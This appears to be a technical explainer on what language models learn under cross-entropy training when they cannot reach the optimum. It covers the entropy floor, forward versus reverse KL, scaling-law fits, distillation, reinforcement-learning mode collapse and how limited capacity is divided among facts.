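# What Language Models Approximate When They Cannot Predict Text Perfectly

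## Cross-entropy training and the optimum it defines

A language model assigns probabilities to text. It reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are short units such as words, word fragments and punctuation marks, drawn from a fixed vocabulary of typically tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. Given the tokens so far, called the context, the model outputs a next-token distribution, which assigns a probability to every entry in the vocabulary, with the probabilities adding up to one. After "The capital of France is", a good model puts most of the probability on "Paris" and spreads the rest over "a", "the", "home" and thousands of other tokens.

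Working one token at a time loses nothing. The chain rule of probability splits the probability of any text into next-token steps:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

If a predictor gets every next-token distribution right, it also gets the probability of every sentence and page right. To write text, a program draws a token from the distribution, appends it to the context and repeats.

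Engineers train the model on a large body of real text, adjusting its parameters (its numerical weights) so that it gives high probability to the tokens that actually came next. This training has an exact mathematical optimum, but no model that anyone can build reaches it. A real model learns a substitute that depends on the training objective, the text and the model's limits. The companies that deploy language models in 2026 then train them further, for instance on curated examples and with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model toward outputs that score well. A chat assistant is therefore no longer a pure predictor of text, though this later training starts from the model that the prediction stage produced.

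### The loss and its floor

The cross-entropy loss is the average negative log probability that the model assigned to the actual next token. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. The loss on a single token is 0.69 nats if the model assigned it a probability of one half, and 6.9 nats if the probability was one in a thousand.

Write p for the true distribution of the next token in some context and q for the model's distribution. Over many occurrences of that context, token y turns up a fraction p(y) of the time and costs −log q(y) each time, so the expected loss is −Σ p(y) log q(y). Adding and subtracting log p(y) inside the sum splits it in two:

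−Σ p(y) log q(y) = −Σ p(y) log p(y) + Σ p(y) log [p(y)/q(y)]

The first term on the right is the entropy of p, which does not depend on q. Its average over contexts is the entropy floor, the part of the loss that remains even when a predictor matches the true distribution of text. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p||q), called the forward KL divergence because the average runs over real text. The reverse version, KL(q||p), averages over the model's own text and favours different compromises. The loss therefore equals the entropy floor plus the forward KL divergence. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, start from the same identity and call its two parts the irreducible and the reducible loss.

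Suppose that only two tokens, A and B, can follow a certain context, and that A follows in 80% of cases.

| Predictor | Probability of A | Probability of B | Loss (nats) | Excess over the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.500 | 0 |
| Timid model | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.592 | 0.092 |
| Overconfident model | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.640 | 0.140 |

All three predictors have the same best guess, A, but different losses. The overconfident model's loss is slightly lower in the 80% of cases where A follows, but the increase in the other 20% outweighs this.

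### Why the unrestricted minimum is the true distribution

For any positive x, log x is at most x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. Put q(y)/p(y) in place of x and sum over the tokens that can occur:

−KL(p||q) = Σ p(y) log [q(y)/p(y)] ≤ Σ q(y) − Σ p(y) ≤ 0

The divergence is therefore never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p. An unrestricted predictor can set q separately in every context, so it can bring the divergence to zero in all of them. The predictor that does this is the prediction optimum, which gives the true probability of every next token in every context. Any predictor that differs from it in contexts that occur has a higher loss. Contexts that never occur have no weight in the average, so the loss does not determine the predictions there.

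The optimal predictor can still be uncertain about the next token. In the example it puts 20% on B, and it cannot do better without more context. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) point out in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* that the entropy of the next token falls as the context before it grows, so a predictor that reads a thousand tokens back has a lower floor than one that reads ten. The optimum and the floor therefore both depend on the body of text, how it is split into tokens and the maximum context length.

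### Three predictors that share a name

People who speak of "the optimal predictor" can mean rather different things. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, kept them apart in an appendix. They start with the prediction optimum, which minimises the loss over all possible functions from contexts to distributions. They then restrict the search to transformers (the standard neural network design for language models) of a given size, and take the one with the lowest loss. With a limit on computation as well as on size, this is the best reachable predictor. Finally there is the model that training actually returns, after a certain number of adjustment steps on a finite sample of text. Its loss splits accordingly:

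loss of the trained model = loss of the prediction optimum + (loss of the best reachable predictor − loss of the prediction optimum) + (loss of the trained model − loss of the best reachable predictor)

A second toy case illustrates this with numbers. Suppose two contexts are equally common and the next token is always A or B. A follows the first context 80% of the time and the second 20% of the time. The prediction optimum has a loss of 0.50 nats. A model too small to tell the contexts apart must give the same distribution in both, so the best it can do is 50% for each token, with a loss of 0.69 nats. If training on an unlucky sample leaves it at 60% for A, its loss is 0.71 nats. Of that loss, 0.50 nats are the floor, 0.19 come from the model's size and 0.02 come from its training.

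The best reachable predictor in this example is calibrated, meaning that tokens it gives a 50% probability follow half the time, but it misses information that was in the context. Real models look similar. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted corrections to 45 public models using only each model's output probabilities, not the context. None of the corrections lowered the loss on fresh text by more than 0.34%. A better correction might lower it further, but on this evidence most of the excess loss comes from missed information rather than systematic over- or underconfidence.

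The distinction matters for a term from AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend. Alignment researchers call a loss function outer aligned at the optimum when every model that performs optimally on it is aligned with our goals. For cross-entropy on natural text, a model performs optimally only if it is the prediction optimum. This leaves open whether the label implies anything about a model that falls short of that optimum.

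### What keeps a model from the optimum

Size is the obvious limit, because a model with a fixed number of parameters can store only so much about which distribution goes with each context.

Too little computation per token is a separate obstacle, although computation usually increases with model size. A transformer uses the same stack of layers for every token, whether it is predicting the second half of a common word or the last digit of a long multiplication. In an ordinary dense model, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so a bigger model also computes more. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, so their computation per token doesn't depend directly on their total size. Qwen3-30B-A3B, one of the models that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues evaluated, stores about 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion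 of them at a time.

Cagnetta and colleagues give a fairly precise account of how finite data limits learning. The statistical link between two tokens weakens with the distance between them, and the sampling noise in a corpus of P tokens shrinks only in proportion to 1/√P. Beyond some distance, the link is too weak to detect above the noise, so the model cannot use context that far back until it has more text to learn from. The group measured how these links weaken with distance and how next-token entropy falls with context length, then used both measurements to predict how fast the loss should fall with more data. The prediction agreed well with results from small transformers they trained on children's stories and Wikipedia articles. Those corpora are small, and whether the account holds for the largest training runs is an open question.

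Imperfect optimisation also adds error. Training moves the parameters in small steps and typically passes over the text once, which does not find even the best fit to the sample. The result also depends on details of the procedure. Hoffmann and colleagues got clearly worse models when they planned the decline of the step size for a run more than 25% longer than the one they carried out. The random seed matters too. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared three copies of a 9.7-billion-parameter model that differed only in their seed, and found that averaging the copies' log-probabilities lowered the loss from 0.446 to 0.435 nats per byte of text. This shows that training produces one of many possible predictors, each with its own errors. It does not prove that a better single model of that size exists, because the averaged predictor is not itself a model of that size.

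Some of the shortfall is deliberate. Hoffmann and colleagues' work led to a rule of thumb that training on about 20 tokens per parameter minimises the loss for a fixed training budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that builders train on far more tokens per parameter than this to obtain small models that are cheap to run. Such a model ends up further from the prediction optimum than one trained at the 20-token ratio on the same budget.

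### The scaling law and its irreducible term

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and summarised their losses in one formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The three terms correspond to the parts of the trained model's loss. E is the entropy floor, A/N^α represents the gap between the prediction optimum and the best predictor with N parameters, and B/D^β represents the loss added by finite data and imperfect optimisation. The fitted values are E = 1.69 nats per token, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

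Adding the two shortfall terms is a modelling choice. Majumdar (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, derives a version in which only the larger term counts, so whichever of parameters and data is scarcer determines the loss. The sum is a special case that applies when developers keep the two in balance. The derivation relies on assumptions about the structure of the tasks in the training mixture, and the additive form is still the usual one.

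In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) refitted the formula to 240 of the data points, read off a published chart, and revised E from 1.69 to 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03. The original fitting software had stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the data points instead of summing them, as a lead author on the 2022 paper confirmed. The correction changes the estimate of how far a model's loss is above the floor E. Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built on their findings, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For a model of that size and training length, the formula gives a loss 0.23 nats above the floor with the original constants and 0.16 with the corrected ones, so almost a third of the originally estimated gap was an artefact of the fit.

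Nobody can settle the matter by measuring the floor directly, which would mean collecting many occurrences of the same context and counting what follows. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ contexts of ten tokens, and most long contexts in any corpus occur exactly once. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) observes that a context that occurs once has one recorded continuation and so a measured entropy of zero. Its true entropy may be large, since much of what shaped the next word is missing from the text. Majumdar lists the writer's tastes, cultural norms and mood among these influences.

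The floor cannot be higher than the loss that any model has achieved on the same text, so every trained model gives an upper bound. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) obtained an upper bound of 2.56 nats per token on its corpus. A model's loss does not give a lower bound, so to get one, researchers have to extrapolate a fitted loss curve to infinite model size and infinite data.

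Such extrapolations are unreliable even well short of infinity. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs and looked for alternative curves that matched the data at least as well as the standard fit. When these curves were extended to 300 times the largest training run, their estimates of the computation needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. Poor fitting explains only part of that spread, since on synthetic data two curves within 1% of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of about 75. The choice of formula adds further uncertainty. *Scaling Laws for Code* reports that, for computer code, the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues implies a substantial floor, while a rival formula, Farseer, implies one close to zero.

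The floor also depends on the text. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) lists fitted values of 1.86 for Wikipedia and 1.37 for Cosmopedia, a corpus of machine-written textbooks and stories.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues produced one of the newest estimates by fitting a shared floor to five families of models on web text from August 2026. They estimate the floor at 0.317 nats per byte, a unit that makes models with different tokens comparable, with a range from 0.260 to 0.334. They capped the range at 0.334 because an existing model had already reached that loss. Pythia, one of the five families, has roughly 4.7 bytes per token, so 0.317 nats per byte is about 1.5 nats per token. This figure does not show that the earlier estimates were too high, because the text and the tokens differ from those of 2022. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call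 uncertainty about the floor the most important limitation of their results. The 9.7-billion-parameter model has a loss of 0.446, so the range for the floor means that the excess could be anywhere from 25% to 42% of the total.

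## Why cross-entropy makes a limited model mass-covering

Cross-entropy training pushes a limited model towards whichever predictor within its reach has the smallest forward KL divergence from the true distribution of text. Forward KL penalises a model heavily for giving almost no probability to text that people write, but only mildly for giving some probability to text that nobody writes. The best reachable predictor therefore tends to be mass-covering, meaning that it gives some probability to everything that occurs, even if it also gives some to text that does not. A mode-seeking predictor concentrates on some of the text that occurs and drops the rest (a mode is a peak of a distribution). Reverse KL is often said to produce mode-seeking fits, although this rule has exceptions, some of them important for language models.

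### The closest member of a limited class

Cross-entropy training is a form of maximum likelihood estimation, which chooses the parameters that make the observed data most probable. If the model can express the true distribution, the estimate approaches it as data accumulate. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, White (1982) found that the estimate still converges to a well-defined limit when the model cannot express the true distribution.

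As the training data grows, the model that minimizes cross-entropy approaches the member of the model class with the smallest forward KL divergence from the true distribution. Statisticians call this member the KL projection of the truth onto the class. Lecture notes from Stanford explain that the expected loss is the entropy of the true distribution plus the forward KL divergence. The entropy is the same for every member of the class, so with enough data, the member that makes the data most probable also has the smallest divergence. If the class excludes the truth, some divergence remains no matter how much data is used.

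The argument requires that the model class have a single closest member and that training find it. Neither condition strictly holds for a neural network, because many parameter settings give the same predictions and training stops short of the minimum. The projection therefore describes the best predictor the network can represent, and describes a trained model only approximately. White also warned that when the model class excludes the true distribution, an estimate may or may not be right about any particular quantity.

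### What each kind of error costs

If a token y follows a context with probability p(y) and the model assigns it probability q(y), it contributes p(y) log [p(y)/q(y)] to the forward KL divergence. For a token with a true probability of 1%, this term is 0.023 nats if the model assigns it a probability of one in a thousand, and 0.092 nats if the model assigns it one in a million. The term grows without limit as q(y) approaches zero.

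For a token that never follows the context, p(y) is zero and so is the term, whatever probability the model gives it. Such nonsense has a cost only because probabilities add up to one. Suppose a model puts a share ε of its probability on nonsense and shrinks everything else in proportion, so that q(y) = (1 − ε)p(y) for every real continuation. Then

KL(p||q) = Σ p(y) log [1/(1 − ε)] = −log(1 − ε)

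With 1% of the probability on nonsense this comes to 0.010 nats, and with 10% to 0.105 nats.

Reverse KL swaps the two penalties. If a model drops continuations that make up a share δ of real text and scales up the rest, the penalty is −log(1 − δ), but the penalty is infinite if the model gives any probability to an impossible continuation.

| Error | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Share ε of probability on text that never occurs | −log(1 − ε) | infinite |
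| No probability on a share δ of real text | infinite | −log(1 − δ) |

A language model never incurs the infinite penalty, because its last step, the softmax function, turns scores into probabilities above zero. The asymmetry still affects training through the gradient, which determines how strongly each score moves. *Rethinking Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Tao and colleagues, 2024) derives this gradient for both directions of KL. With respect to the score of token y, the gradient of forward KL is q(y) − p(y), and the gradient of reverse KL is q(y) · (log [q(y)/p(y)] − KL(q||p)).

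If a token has a true probability of 10% but the model gives it one in a million, with the other tokens in the right proportions, forward KL pushes its score up with a strength of 0.1. Under reverse KL the push is about 0.00001, roughly 8,600 times weaker, because it is multiplied by q(y), the model's tiny probability for that token. A model trained on reverse KL therefore gets hardly any signal to restore a continuation it has dropped.

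### One bell curve for two peaks

The usual illustration uses continuous distributions. The true distribution is an equal mixture of two Gaussians, N(−3, 1) and N(3, 1), so its density has peaks at −3 and 3 and a deep valley at 0. The model can only be a single Gaussian, with mean m and variance s².

The forward KL fit minimises the expected negative log density under the mixture:

E_p[(x − m)²]/(2s²) + ½ log(2πs²)

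Setting the derivatives to zero gives m = E_p[x] and s² = Var_p[x]. By symmetry, the mean is 0. The variance is 1 from within each peak plus 3² = 9 from the distance of the peaks from the centre, so s² = 10. This fit matches the true mean and variance but has the wrong shape. Its density at 0 is 0.126, about 28 times the true density of 0.0044. It puts 25% of its probability between −1 and 1, where the true distribution has 2.3%.

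Reverse KL has no such simple solution, but its minimum lies very close to one of the two peaks. A fit that ignores the other peak has a reverse KL close to −log(1 − ½), or 0.69 nats, which matches the formula for dropped text.

| Fitted Gaussian | Forward KL (nats) | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, variance 10 | 0.46 | 0.94 |
| Mean 3, variance 1 | 8.31 | 0.69 |

Either peak does equally well under reverse KL, so the starting point of the search decides which one the fit ends up on.

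### Two contexts, one prediction

Within a single context, a language model can give any number of tokens a high probability, so it can cover several likely tokens without also raising the probability of unlikely ones. It is limited mainly in how well it can tell contexts apart, and it has to make the same prediction for contexts it can't distinguish.

Suppose a common context accounts for 90% of occurrences and a rare one for 10%. After the common context, token A follows 99% of the time and token B 1%. After the rare context the figures are reversed. Write w₁ = 0.9 and w₂ = 0.1 for the weights, p₁ and p₂ for the two true distributions and q for the shared prediction. The cross-entropy loss is

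−Σᵢ wᵢ Σ_y pᵢ(y) log q(y) = −Σ_y [w₁p₁(y) + w₂p₂(y)] log q(y)

This is the loss against the weighted arithmetic average of p₁ and p₂, so the best q equals that average. Under this q, the probability of A is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.892.

For reverse KL, the quantity to minimise is

Σᵢ wᵢ KL(q||pᵢ) = Σ_y q(y) [log q(y) − w₁ log p₁(y) − w₂ log p₂(y)]

The last two terms are the logarithm of p₁(y)^w₁ · p₂(y)^w₂, the weighted geometric average. Let Z be the sum of this average over all tokens, and let G be the average divided by Z, so that G sums to 1. The expression then equals KL(q||G) − log Z. Since Z does not depend on q, the best q is G. Under G, the odds of A against B are 99^0.9 × 99^(−0.1) = 99^0.8, or about 39.5 to 1, so A has a probability of about 0.975.

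Under forward KL, the model gives token B a probability of 10.8% in both contexts. The probability stays this high because B is nearly always right in the rare context, but it makes B appear about once in nine times in the common context, instead of once in a hundred. The excess probability goes to a continuation that fits a different context, so the error can look quite plausible.

The contrast is starker when one continuation is acceptable in every context. Suppose two equally common questions have the same three possible replies: answer X, answer Y and "it depends". Their probabilities are 60%, 0.1% and 39.9% after one question, and X and Y swap probabilities after the other. A model that confuses the questions and minimises forward KL gives about 30% to X, 30% to Y and 40% to "it depends". The geometric average gives "it depends" 89% and each specific answer 5.5%, because a low probability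 after either question greatly reduces a reply's geometric average.

Suppose a limited model can multiply all its log-probabilities by a factor λ before renormalising. The derivative of the expected loss with respect to λ, taken at λ = 1, is the cross-entropy loss minus the model's own average entropy. This derivative is zero at the minimum, so the two are equal. The model's predictions are therefore more spread out than the truth, and their average entropy exceeds the true entropy by exactly as much as the loss does. In the example with tokens A and B, the loss and the model's entropy are both 0.342 nats, while the true entropy is 0.056 nats.

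*Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) describes the same equality in real models after pretraining and fine-tuning on examples, and concludes that larger models have lower entropy because their loss is lower. The equality is also consistent with the small gains that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues got from correcting the output probabilities of public models.

### Sharper decoding and loss truncation

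One remedy is to change how text is sampled, without retraining the model. Low-temperature decoding raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, with T below 1, and renormalises. At T = 0.5, the shared prediction for A rises from 0.892 to 0.986. This brings token B close to its proper rate in the common context, but it also lowers B's probability in the rare context from 10.8% to 1.4%.

Sharpening works less well if the model's distribution peaks in the wrong place. In the two-peak example, temperature T turns the fit N(0, 10) into N(0, 10T). Lowering T narrows the curve around 0, where the true density is very low. Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, use a similar example to argue for changing the training loss.

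They studied news headlines paired with articles. They checked 300 headlines by hand, and 35% contained facts absent from the article, such as the day of the week. These headlines had an average loss of 34.3, compared with 20.5 for headlines that the article fully supported. A model can lower its loss on them only by giving probability to invented details, and it will then produce such details for other articles too.

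Loss truncation is meant to address this problem. Training starts normally, so that the losses become informative. The program then tracks the loss that a fraction c of recent examples exceeds, and skips the examples above it. Kang and Hashimoto set c to 0.6 for the headlines, far more than the 35% that were inaccurate in their hand-checked sample. If that sample is representative, the method also discarded many accurate headlines.

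They compared the result with ordinary training under several decoding methods. Top-k and top-p sampling draw each token from only the most probable ones, and beam search looks for a whole text that is highly probable. Rejection sampling here means drawing many headlines and choosing among the most probable. The overall score measures how hard it is to tell the model's headlines from human ones, and its components are quality and diversity.

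| Training and decoding | Quality | Diversity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss, full sampling | 0.58 | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Ordinary loss, top-p (p = 0.9) | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| Ordinary loss, top-k (k = 100) | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| Ordinary loss, beam search | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Loss truncation, full sampling | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.58 |
| Loss truncation, rejection sampling | 0.92 | 0.12 | 0.04 |

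Truncation improved quality a good deal with a modest loss of diversity, a better trade-off than any of the decoders achieved. This supports the view that covering hard examples degrades the rest of the output. The overall gain of 0.03 is small, though, and the models were LSTMs, an older type of network. Human raters also scored truncation with rejection sampling at 3.79 for factual accuracy, compared with 3.63 for the human headlines and 2.96 for full sampling from the ordinary model. That result does not isolate the effect of the loss, because rejection sampling alone removes most of the diversity.

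### Reversing the divergence in distillation

Training a language model on forward KL requires only samples from the true distribution, which a corpus provides. Reverse KL requires the true probability of whatever text the model produces, which is unknown, so raw text alone is not enough. Distillation avoids this problem by training a small student model to imitate a larger teacher model. The teacher assigns a probability to any text, so engineers can train the student with either forward or reverse KL.

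In *MiniLLM*, Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023) argued for reverse KL because a teacher's distribution over whole responses has many more modes than a small student can express. Forward KL makes such a student put probability on text that the teacher would hardly ever produce. Their method samples responses from the student, then raises the student's probability of those that are more likely under the teacher than under the student.

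MiniLLM's advantage over token-by-token forward KL did not consistently shrink as students got larger. GPT-4 graded each model's answers relative to reference answers. On one test set, a 1.3-billion-parameter OPT student scored 60.7 with MiniLLM and 52.7 with forward KL. This 8.0-point advantage shrank to 2.7 points for a 2.7-billion-parameter student and 2.2 for a 6.7-billion-parameter one, as the capacity argument predicts. Among GPT-2 students, however, the advantage grew from 0.6 points at 340 million parameters to 1.3 at 760 million.

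Besides reversing the divergence, MiniLLM trains the student on its own output, which Gu and colleagues credit with reducing the mismatch between training and use. They also had to mix the teacher into the sampling, because small students sometimes produced degenerate text, such as repeated phrases, to which the teacher assigned high probability. Training with reverse KL therefore depends on the teacher's probabilities being sensible for text that the teacher would never generate.

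Wu and colleagues isolated the effect of the divergence better by training students on a fixed set of responses with either forward or reverse KL. They scored the answers by Rouge-L, which measures overlap with a reference answer. Reverse KL did better in five of six comparisons, by 0.08 to 1.71 points, and forward KL did better in the sixth, by 0.84. On one test that the MiniLLM paper also used, with a 120-million-parameter GPT-2 student and a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher, reverse KL scored 17.9 and forward KL 16.6. MiniLLM had scored 25.3 with the same pairing. Much of MiniLLM's gain probably comes from training on the student's own output and from its extra training text rather than from the direction of the divergence.

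Wu and colleagues go further, disputing that the textbook contrast between forward and reverse KL applies to language models. They argue that the contrast relies on a continuous distribution and a student that can have only one peak, whereas a language model's distribution over tokens is discrete and can have any shape. If each score can move freely, the gradients of both divergences vanish only where the student equals the teacher. In their toy experiments, both fits converged to the teacher's distribution after 200 passes. Early in training, forward KL fitted the probable tokens, while reverse KL fitted the improbable ones.

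Their proof is correct for one context at a time, and it refutes the single-Gaussian picture as a model of next-token prediction. It does not cover a student that has to share a prediction between contexts. In the example with tokens A and B, the forward gradient for the shared score is the weighted sum of q − p₁ and q − p₂. It is zero when q is the weighted arithmetic average of p₁ and p₂, which matches neither context. The reverse gradient is zero at their weighted geometric average. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) makes the more general objection that the equivalence requires enough student capacity and exact optimisation, and that distillation rarely has either.

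In practice, neither direction of KL is best for every task. In Wu and colleagues' breakdown by task, forward KL did better on closed questions and summaries, and reverse KL did better on brainstorming and classification. *A Survey on Knowledge Distillation of Large Language Models* (2024) likewise reports that the best divergence depends on the task. A combination of both directions, weighted by where the student's errors are largest, beat either one alone on all three of Wu and colleagues' main test sets.

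### Why reinforcement learning narrows a model

Reinforcement learning often makes a model's output less varied, and a common explanation is that it minimises reverse KL. The usual objective rewards good responses and penalises drift from the model at the start of this training stage, called the reference model. With π for the model in training, π₀ for the reference, R for the reward and β for the strength of the penalty, training maximises

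E_π[R] − β KL(π||π₀)

*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) shows how the two terms combine into one divergence. If the target distribution π* is proportional to π₀ · exp(R/β), the objective equals −β KL(π||π*) plus a constant. Training therefore minimises a reverse KL divergence, but the target is now π*, which the reward and the reference model define together, and no longer the distribution of human text.

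GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, conclude that the shape of this target explains the loss of variety better than the slogan "reverse KL seeks modes". For any two responses a and b,

π*(a)/π*(b) = [π₀(a)/π₀(b)] · exp([R(a) − R(b)]/β)

At a low penalty such as β = 0.001, a reward advantage of 0.01 multiplies a response's odds over another by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If two correct responses earn the same reward, the exponential factor is 1, so one that was nine times rarer than the other stays nine times rarer, however low the penalty. Even an optimiser that matches the target exactly therefore returns a narrow model, because the target itself is narrow.

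Even with a forward KL penalty, nearly all the probability can end up on one strategy. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives the optimum for an objective with the penalty β KL(π₀||π). If the reference model uses two strategies equally often, their rewards are 1 and 0, and β is 0.01, the worse strategy keeps a probability of about 0.005 at the optimum. Under the ordinary reverse KL penalty, it would keep about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

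*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the ordinary penalty prevents mode collapse, in the sense that every response the reference model could give keeps a probability above zero. Even a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ satisfies the theorem, although in practice users will never see a response that unlikely.

GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy is to change the target by raising the reward of good responses that have low probability under the reference model, until all good responses are equally probable under π*. Two responses a and b are equally probable when R(a) − R(b) = β log [π₀(b)/π₀(a)], which gives the size of the bonus. In their experiments with language models and models that generate molecules, this made the output more varied without reducing its quality, under either direction of the penalty.

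Researchers still disagree about how much the divergence matters. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) says it is key to preventing the loss of variety but has been neglected, and attributes the loss partly to the mode-seeking reverse penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* attributes the loss to maximising average reward, which supports GX-Chen and colleagues' emphasis on the objective as a whole.

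Fine-tuning on example responses can erase more of a model's earlier abilities than reinforcement learning does, even though it minimises forward KL and the slogans might lead one to expect the opposite. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) illustrates this with a two-peaked model. Forward KL spreads the model over the new examples and pulls probability away from the old peak, while reverse KL moves one peak toward the target and leaves the other largely undisturbed. Forward KL makes the model cover only the distribution that supplies the examples, so the loss does nothing to preserve earlier material that is missing from them.

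## How limited capacity is divided between common and rare material

A model with limited capacity makes the same prediction in contexts it cannot tell apart. To give the right birthplace for each of two people, it must store information about both. Training text contains far more such information than the parameters can hold. Because the cross-entropy loss is an average, a piece of information reduces the loss in proportion to how often it improves a prediction. In the simplest theory, the model stores the most frequently useful information first and stores nothing below a certain frequency. Experiments support much of this, though real training also wastes capacity in ways the theory rules out.

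### How many bits a parameter can hold

A model's capacity is the number of bits of information it can store about the text distribution. One bit is enough to choose between two equally likely possibilities and corresponds to 0.69 nats of loss.

To measure capacity, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented up to 20 million people and gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. A model cannot infer random attributes from anything else, so it has to store them, which takes about 48 bits per person besides the name. They turned the attributes into sentences, trained models on them, and used the loss on the names and attribute values to calculate how many bits each model must have stored. Models with 1 million to 500 million parameters stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when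 it appeared 100 times. None exceeded 2.3 bits. Rounding the trained parameters to 8 bits each made almost no difference, while rounding them to 4 bits cut the capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on strings of random tokens, whose information content they knew exactly. They measured memorisation as that content minus the number of bits needed to encode the strings with the trained model's help. The average was 3.5 bits per parameter for models trained in 16-bit precision and 3.8 for 32-bit precision, so doubling the precision added only about 9%. These averages are higher than Allen-Zhu and Li's biography figure, but they include any saving in the encoding of a random string, whereas the biography figure counts facts that the model can produce from a person's name in varied wording. The averages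 come from models with fewer than 7 million parameters, so applying them to models thousands of times larger is an extrapolation.

Capacity is scarce at either 2 or 3.6 bits per parameter. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store about 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits per training token. Even so, Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a 7-billion-parameter model could store 14 billion bits of knowledge, more than English Wikipedia and English textbooks contain combined. It could hold all of that only if nothing else took up the space.

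### The value of a bit

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, a different group from the one behind MiniLLM, worked out how a model with a fixed capacity should use it. They treat the state of the world as an unknown θ. In one possible world a certain person was born in 1996, in another in 1999, and each world has its own distribution of text, D_θ. A training procedure turns D_θ into a model. The mutual information I(model; D_θ) is the number of bits that the model reveals about which world produced it, and this serves as the measure of what the model has stored. The lowest average loss that M bits allow is then

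F(M) = inf { expected loss : I(model; D_θ) ≤ M }

where the infimum, or greatest lower bound, runs over all training procedures. Gu and colleagues call a procedure that achieves F(M) an optimal bounded-capacity learner. It resembles the best reachable predictor, except that storage is its only limit. It has unlimited data and computation.

In this theory, a fact is a set of contexts that all have the same correct next token, such as the many ways of leading up to a person's birth year. Suppose these contexts come up with total frequency p, and a model that hasn't stored the fact has H bits of uncertainty about the next token. Storing the fact takes H bits and lowers the average loss by p · H. Each bit therefore lowers the loss by p, however large the fact is.

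Three invented facts show how this works:

| Fact | Frequency | Bits to store it | Saving in average loss (bits per token) | Saving per stored bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 10,000 tokens | 6 | 0.00060 | 0.00010 |
| B | 1 in 50,000 tokens | 16 | 0.00032 | 0.00002 |
| C | 1 in 100,000 tokens | 8 | 0.00008 | 0.00001 |

With 14 bits of capacity, the best choice is to store all of A and half of B, which saves 0.00076 bits per token. Storing half of B narrows about 65,000 candidate answers to 256. Storing all of A and C would also take 14 bits but would save only 0.00068 bits per token. This is the fractional knapsack problem, in which a bag of limited size must be filled with divisible goods. The solution is to pack the goods with the highest value per unit of space first.

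If all the facts are equally frequent, the order does not matter, and the theorem is simple:

F(M) = C + p · max(H_tot − M, 0)

H_tot is the number of bits in all the facts together, and C is the loss that remains with unlimited capacity. M bits of storage can remove at most M bits of uncertainty about the answers, and each bit removed lowers the loss by p, so no procedure can achieve a loss below C + p(H_tot − M). A rather artificial procedure reaches this bound by storing all the facts with probability M/H_tot and otherwise storing none. The lowest achievable loss therefore falls in a straight line as M grows, until the model has stored everything. This agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that the knowledge in a well-trained model grows in proportion to its size when it trains only on biographies.

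### Facts in competition with web text

The straight line disappears once other text competes for the capacity. Suppose that a share r of the training text consists of equally frequent facts and the remaining 1 − r is web text. Gu and colleagues call r the mixing ratio. If the model devotes m of its M bits to the facts, its loss is at least

r · F₁(m) + (1 − r) · F₂(M − m)

where F₁ and F₂ are the lowest possible losses on the facts and on the web text. Moving one bit from web text to facts saves r · p, where p is now the frequency of each fact within its own part of the text. It costs (1 − r) · (−F₂′(M)), where −F₂′(M) is the amount by which the last bit lowered the loss on web text. If the cost is higher than the saving, the best number of bits to spend on facts is zero.

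The value of a further bit for web text falls as capacity grows. Let M₀ be the capacity at which the two uses are equally valuable, so that −F₂′(M₀) = r · p/(1 − r). The phase-transition theorem then has two parts:

- If M ≤ M₀, the loss on the facts is F₁(0), the loss of a model that has stored none of them.
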